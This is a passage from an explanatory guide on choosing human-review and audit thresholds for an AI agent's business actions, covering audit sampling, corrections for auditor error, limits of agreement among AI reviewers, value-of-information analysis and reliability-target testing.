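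A simpler plan may provide most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted cases into ten groups by automatic score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the human labels. In their main tests, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse where cases varied despite confident scores. They recommend starting with the simple plan. For the company, that means sampling its refund groups in proportion to size until it has evidence that a more complicated method would do better.

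### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and a few false alarms can swamp a low error rate. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. It uses the auditor's detection rate, here called sensitivity, and her specificity, the share of good actions she marks as good:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that over several months auditors check 1,000 refunds and report 24 as wrong. In tests with known cases, they detect 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly mark 1% of good ones. The corrected error rate is (0.024 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 1.6%. Roughly 10 of the 24 reported errors were good refunds.

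The correction needs accurate estimates of the auditor's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, because the formula would otherwise give a negative number. The specificity estimate came from 94 pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 9%. An auditor with such an uncertain false-alarm rate would be useless for measuring a refund error rate of 1%.

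*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the denominator is small. If an auditor marked 60% of wrong actions and 40% of good ones as wrong, the company would divide by the difference, 0.2, which multiplies any chance error in the reported rate by five.

When a more careful expert has rechecked a random subset of the cases, prediction-powered inference is usually a better correction than Rogan and Gladen's formula. Chen and colleagues prove that it has lower variance in large samples. In the refund example with the model's labels, the older formula would have a standard error of about 1.8 points.

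No formula can help if the auditor never reports an error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 defects. This was partly because the developers hadn't set up the gate to use the AI judge's findings. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A company that uses software as its auditor should plant some known errors and confirm that they reach the final report.

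An auditor who marks one correct bank change in a thousand as wrong would report an error rate five times the threshold even if the agent never made a mistake, so someone should confirm each reported error with the supplier. If the auditor also misses one wrong change in ten, the company needs about 16,700 clean audits instead of 15,000.

### What agreement among reviewers cannot show

A company can't replace audits by having several AI reviewers check each action and trusting their verdict when they agree. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, November 2026) shows why this fails even with unlimited data. Reviewers built on similar models may all rely on the same misleading features of a case. Their answers would then look the same whether the shared judgment was right or wrong, and adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't reveal which.

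In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers read 1,000 papers submitted to a conference and nominate 200 for human experts, who accept 120. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 papers are acceptable.

| Evidence | Share of acceptable papers that the AI reviewers found |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewers' nominations alone | Unknown |
| Plus the experts' decisions on the 200 | 13% to 100% |
| Plus a record of which reviewers nominated each paper | 13% to 44% |

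The 13% is the worst case, in which all 800 unread papers are acceptable and the reviewers found 120 out of 920. The 44% is based on how little the reviewers' findings overlapped. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 alone and only 6 together. If a paper found by one reviewer is at least as likely as other acceptable papers to be found by a second, the three must have missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150. That assumption can fail when reviewers specialize in different subjects.

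The conference has capacity for 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI reviewer, if it resembled the first three, would add at most 30 acceptable papers. Auditing 192 papers drawn at random from the 800 would use nearly all of those reviews, but it would estimate the number of acceptable papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the reviewers. The size of the audit doesn't depend on the number of AI reviewers.

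The company can apply the overlap calculation to its refunds if it has two automated checks that flag refunds separately. Suppose each check finds 4 wrong refunds that the other misses, and both find another 2. Under the same assumption, the two checks have together missed at least 4 × 4/2 = 8. The company only has to record which check flagged each refund, but the result is only a minimum, and it won't reveal a scam that neither check can recognize.

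### How much to audit

An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change what the company does. The company already reviews every bank change, and no realistic number of audits would justify stopping, so it has no reason to audit them to set their review threshold. It does have a reason to audit refunds, because a new scam could make some of them worth reviewing.

The middle group has 150 refunds a month and a normal error rate of 4%. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that a scam has raised the rate to 30%. If it has, a perfect $5 review would save a net $7 per refund on average, or $6,300 over the six months that the scam might otherwise last. If there is no scam, reviewing these refunds loses the company $510 in the first month, after which the managers can tell from the clerk's findings that the error rate is normal.

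Each audit costs $10, and the company starts reviewing if more than 12.5% of the audited refunds are wrong.

| Audits | Chance of detecting the scam | Chance of a false alarm | Expected net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 18% | $389 |
| 10 | 85% | 6% | $409 |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | $387 |
| 50 | Over 99% | Under 1% | $127 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | −$370 |

About ten audits are enough, and anything from 5 to 20 does nearly as well. Ten audits would give a very poor estimate of the error rate, but the company only has to tell a rate of 4% from one of 30%. The result depends heavily on the managers' guess that the chance of a scam is 10%. If they had guessed 1%, ten audits would cost more than they were expected to save.

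If a company repeats the audit every month and each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. GLIDE includes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company runs the audit. The monitor needs about 50 human labels in each batch, and it reacts slowly to a change after a long stable period because it averages over the whole history.

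However well the company chooses its sample, auditors find mistakes only after the money has gone. If they discover the refund scam at the end of its first month, they can prevent the second month's losses but not the $1,800 in wrong refunds already paid. The company can accept that delay for refunds, where each mistake is small and the same mistake tends to recur. But a forged change of bank details costs $25,000 the first time, and the thief has been paid before an auditor reads the email.

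## Testing the whole policy and revising it

The company now has a threshold for each kind of action, and each depends on estimates that could be wrong. It can test a threshold by changing the estimates and checking whether the decision changes.

Suppose a clerk reads each request to change a supplier's bank details. The error probability (p) is between 0.1% and 1%, the harm (L) is between $5,000 and $100,000, and the share of forgeries the clerk catches (d) is between 5% and 60%. Each review then prevents an average loss of p × L × d.

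| Error probability | Harm | Loss prevented if she catches 5% | Loss prevented if she catches 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $0.25 | $3 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $5 | $60 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $2.50 | $30 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $50 | $600 |

A review costs $5, so it saves money in four of the eight cases, loses money in three and breaks even in one. If the clerk also rejects 6% of genuine changes, the cost rises to about $8 and the break-even case becomes a loss.

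Changing one estimate at a time would have missed this. With the company's usual figures (0.5%, $25,000 and 60%), a review prevents $75 of loss. If any one figure drops to its minimum, a review still prevents at least $6.25, so review would look safe. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes this one-way test as the usual method in health modelling, but warns that holding the other inputs at their best guesses ignores the uncertainty about them.

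A company can test a whole policy in a similar way. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on language models' spatial reasoning, varies the harm of a missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a review and looks for the point where reviewing everything becomes cheaper. Suppose the company reviews only the 50 refunds that the scoring model flags, which costs $250 a month and leaves 10 mistakes. With a perfect clerk, this policy is cheaper overall than reviewing no refunds or all of them if a wrong refund costs between $25 and $475. The actual figure of $40 is close to the lower end, so a less accurate clerk was enough to reverse the decision.

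### Which input to refine first

Harm is often the least certain input. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine security experts estimated how much AI adds to the risk of an attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the damage, than about probabilities. Harm also has the widest range in the bank-details table, a factor of 20.

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that matter when deciding whether to refine an input: how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the result, and how close the decision is. A wide range alone therefore doesn't make an input worth refining.

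Howard's clairvoyant combines all three. Suppose the company considers the eight cases in the table equally likely. A review then prevents about $94 in losses on average, so the company reviews each bank change. Learning the true value of any single input is worth nothing, because it would never change that decision. Learning both the harm and the detection rate is worth about 91 cents per bank change, because the company would stop these reviews if both turned out to be low. Learning all three inputs is worth $1.16 per bank change.

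Learning both the harm and the detection rate is worth about $435 over a year's 480 bank changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend collecting more data only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Checking twenty planted forgeries takes about $100 of clerks' time, and looking through supplier invoices might take an hour, so the company should do both.

Glynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of cancer treatment with 21 uncertain inputs. Only two were worth learning on their own, and learning both was worth more than four times the sum of their separate values. Learning a third as well captured nearly all the possible gain. They recommend adding inputs in order of value until adding another gains nothing.

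An input stops mattering when all its plausible values lead to the same decision. If the company found that the harm was at least $25,000 and that its clerks caught at least 30% of forgeries, a review would prevent an expected loss of at least $7.50 even at the lowest error probability. The company would then not need a better estimate of p to choose between review and auto-approval. Changing the check can also settle the decision. A $9 phone call that catches 90% of forgeries costs more than it saves only if both the error probability and the harm are at their lowest.

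### Aiming for reliability instead

Some companies would rather set a required accuracy and find the cheapest policy that meets it. This suits a company that has promised its customers a certain accuracy or can't agree on how much its mistakes cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) takes this approach in a simulation of US food aid. It counts how many of the 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates above 6% each review method would bring below that level. It then repeats the count under different assumptions, such as slower reviewers or risk scores no better than random.

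A reliability target counts every mistake equally, which can lead the company to review the wrong actions. Suppose it wants 99% of its 1,044 monthly actions to be right, up from about 98.1% without review. The cheapest way to get there is to review the 50 flagged refunds, which removes 10 mistakes for $250. Reviewing all 40 bank changes would remove only 0.2 mistakes on average, so the company would not review them.

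| Policy | Actions that are right | Expected monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest policy that reaches 99% | 99.0% | $6,050 |
| Separate threshold c/L for each action | 98.1% | $1,020 |

The policy that misses the target costs about a sixth as much. The company could avoid the problem by setting a separate target for each kind of action or adding a limit on large losses.

Like any threshold, a target implies how much the company will pay to catch a mistake. Raising the target from 99% to 99.5% would mean reviewing about 125 refunds from the middle group, where 4% are wrong. Those reviews would cost $125 for each mistake found, about three times what a wrong refund costs the company.

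### Choose, freeze, test

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Scale AI's framework for choosing a policy by reliability and then testing it. In its medical audit example, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence. The policy accepts answers above a confidence cut-off and sends the rest to a person.

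The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent on every case, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. On half the cases, find the cut-off that meets the target with the fewest reviews.
3. Freeze that cut-off.
4. Apply it to the other half, and pass the policy only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the target.

If a policy fails its test and the company adjusts it, the company needs new cases for the next test, because reusing the same ones would mean fitting the policy to the test.

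The reliability of the whole system is

(share accepted × share of those that are right) + (share reviewed × reviewer success)

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases with a target of 76%. No clinician reviewed these cases, so they assumed a reviewer success rate of 90%, meaning that a reviewed case has a 90% chance of ending up right.

| System | Right without review | Cases reviewed | Reviewer success needed to pass | Result |
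| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% | Passed |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | None is enough | Failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% | Passed, with no automation |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 would be more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

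GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2%, but the lower bound was only 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, so the only usable cut-off was one that sent every action to review.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy on one half of the data and tested it on the other. When they aimed five percentage points above the target in choosing each cut-off, 95% of the resulting policies passed across 31 targets. Without that margin, only 46% passed.

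The assumption about reviewers mattered even more.

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share reviewed, all systems and targets | GPT-5.4 at 76% | Sonnet 5 at 76% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 76.3% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

When the assumed success rate of reviewers fell from 90% to 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time is hardly better than the agent on the answers the agent is most confident in, so each review adds little. With perfect reviewers, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 nearly disappears. The comparison between the two systems therefore depends on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured. Real reviewers may also do worse on the hard cases that the agent passes to them.

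The share reviewed also depends on what counts as a right answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted correct answers reached by a seriously flawed process as failures, the average share reviewed rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

The company could use this procedure for refunds by choosing a cut-off on one month's data and testing it on the next month's. It wouldn't work for bank changes, which would need about 15,000 test cases without a mistake.

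### When mistakes spread

If the agent records the wrong price for a supplier's goods, later orders will repeat the error until somebody notices. In their October 2026 book, Darapaneni and colleagues give a simple formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions the company auto-approves, h is the expected loss from one unreviewed action by itself (pL), and β is how strongly mistakes spread. The formula assumes reviewers are perfect.

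If β is zero, the company should review everything or nothing, depending on whether h is above or below c. If mistakes spread, each additional auto-approved action adds more harm than the last, because it can build on more unreviewed work. The best share to auto-approve is then

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

as long as that is between 0 and 1.

Suppose h is $2, c is $5 and β is 1.5. Reviewing everything costs $5 per action. Reviewing nothing also costs $5, because the spread of mistakes raises the loss from $2 to $5. Reviewing half of them costs $4.25 per action. With these values of c and β, partial review is best whenever h is between $1.25 and $5. The company's refunds, where h is 80 cents, still don't need review.

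Darapaneni and colleagues work through examples for three agents, with β at 1.5. If h is 80% of the review cost, the company should auto-approve only 8% of actions, and if h is above the review cost, it should auto-approve none. For a low-stakes agent, they put h at a third of the review cost and recommend auto-approving 78% of actions. But their formula gives 67% when the ratio of h to the review cost is exactly one third, and 78% when it is 0.30.

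The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured these parameters in a real deployment, so the formula shows only why partial review can be best. The formula also treats all actions alike. A company that knows which actions other actions depend on should review those first. For example, it should review a change to the price list before the orders that use it.

A company can't test such a policy on saved runs, because when a reviewer corrects the price, every later order changes. Chatrath and colleagues note that the company has to run or simulate the agent again under each policy, and they leave large tests of this kind to future work.

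### When to recompute

How much of the test a company must repeat depends on what has changed. Under Scale AI's framework, if only the target, the costs or the reviewers have changed, the company can recalculate from its saved runs. If its definition of a right answer has changed, it can rescore those runs, provided they contain the necessary information. If the agent, its tools or the kind of work has changed, it must run the agent again.

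| Event | Estimates it can affect | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Error probability, detection rate | Run the agent again on the test cases |
| New tool | Error probability, harm | Run the agent with the tool, and list what the tool can damage |
| New reviewers or a new approval prompt | Detection rate, false rejections, review cost | Plant test errors, then recalculate |
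| Incident | Any estimate that the incident contradicts | Compare the incident with what the policy predicted |

An incident can happen even when the threshold is right. If 0.5% of the company's 480 yearly bank changes are forgeries and phone calls catch 90% of them, an average of about 0.24 frauds a year should succeed. Even if every estimate were right, at least one would succeed in about one year in five. Two or more in a year should happen only about once in 40 years, so that would suggest that forgeries have become more common or that the clerks have stopped calling.

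### Signs of a bad threshold

Chatrath and colleagues don't cover how to tell between tests that a policy has stopped working. The company can watch for signs of this in its approval rate, its queue and the harm done by auto-approved actions.

A high approval rate is a warning sign only if it is higher than the company's own estimates imply. The expected share of rejections is pd + (1 − p)f, where p is the error rate among flagged actions, d is the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop, and f is the share of good actions they stop. If 20% of flagged refunds are wrong, and clerks stop 60% of the wrong ones and 6% of the good ones, they should reject about 17%. If they approve 99% instead, either the scoring model no longer finds the bad refunds or the clerks no longer read the ones it flags. The company can find out which by planting errors and checking whether the clerks catch them.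 For changes to bank details that a clerk confirms by phone, an approval rate above 99% is normal.

A growing queue means that the review cost in the formula is out of date, but the company has to find out why the queue is growing before it raises the threshold.

Harm from auto-approved actions is the most direct sign that the threshold may need revising, and the company learns of it from audits and complaints. Some harm is expected, since the policy accepts about 20 wrong refunds a month. The threshold needs attention if the error rate in any group rises above its break-even level, or if mistakes cluster just below a limit. For example, if the company reviews refunds above $250 and wrong refunds of $240 become common, somebody has probably learned the limit.

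### The charge of false precision

A critic could say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. The bank-details table supports that criticism, because the value of the same review ranges from 25 cents to $600. Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that companies' current methods of assessing AI risk rely heavily on subjective judgment.

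The way someone describes an event can also make its risk look large or small. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be unlikely in any one interaction with an AI system but likely over a year. The company's chance of receiving a forgery is 0.5% per bank change and about 91% per year. An expected-loss model avoids this ambiguity if it measures both the probability and the review cost per action.

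*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that for the most advanced AI systems, people can't even imagine all the relevant events, let alone give them probabilities. This is a serious objection to any claim that a model covers every harm. It is a weaker objection to a threshold for changes to bank details, where the company knows what the thief wants.

The usual alternative, sorting actions into tiers such as low, medium and high risk, also relies on guesses. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns agents to tiers using a score that gives 60% of the weight to impact multiplied by autonomy, and 40% to the risk from the agent's tools. An agent belongs in the top tier if it scores at least 75% of the maximum. An agent with an impact of 8 out of 10, an autonomy of 5 out of 5 and a tool risk of 10 out of 20 scores 28, just short of the 28.5 needed. With weights of 70% and 30%, it would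 be in the top tier. A manager who sees only "tier 2" can't tell how close the agent came to the top tier.

Tiers can also put risks in the wrong order, as the severity scores did with refunds. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Anthony Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second would arguably rate as the higher risk because each spill is larger. But the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

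Numerical forecasts are also easier to check for errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that later records can disprove a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage much more easily than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly". They acknowledge that data on actual harm from AI are still scarce, so many of these checks will have to wait.

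The critic is right that the company shouldn't report that a review is worth exactly $75. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and stating how strong the evidence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses broad bands of likelihood for a similar reason. A band is often enough to tell whether the error probability is above the review threshold. If the error probability for bank changes is between 0.1% and 1%, the whole range is above 0.053%, the threshold at which having the company's clerks read the requests becomes worth the cost.

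### When a coarse rule does as well

If every plausible estimate leads to the same decision, the company loses nothing by using a simple rule. The rule "auto-approve refunds and review everything else" leads to the same decisions as the three separate thresholds, so its expected cost is also $1,020 a month. The company still had to do the calculation once to find out that the simple rule was good enough.

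Coarse rules also did well in two experiments. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person and applied the confidence cut-off only to the rest. It needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste them. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones. The rule would keep sending indeterminate answers to people even if a new model became better at judging when the evidence was unclear.

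*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) simulates organizations that audit some of their agents' work. In one set of conditions, auditing a fixed 10% of the work did about 2% better than choosing audits by the value of the information they would provide. When conditions slowly changed, the fixed rate did about 2% worse. A fixed rate may therefore be enough while an agent and its work stay the same, as long as somebody checks for changes in either.

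Other rules of thumb don't fit human review. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest spending no more than about a third of the expected loss on controls, based on a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb about information security. That result assumes that each additional dollar of protection achieves less than the one before, which isn't true of a single review. If an action has an expected loss of $6, a perfect $5 review costs 83% of that loss and still saves a dollar.

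The simple rule for refunds also stops working above $250, where a review starts to pay for itself. At the usual error rate, auto-approving ten $2,000 refunds would lose an expected $400, while perfect reviews of all ten would cost $50.
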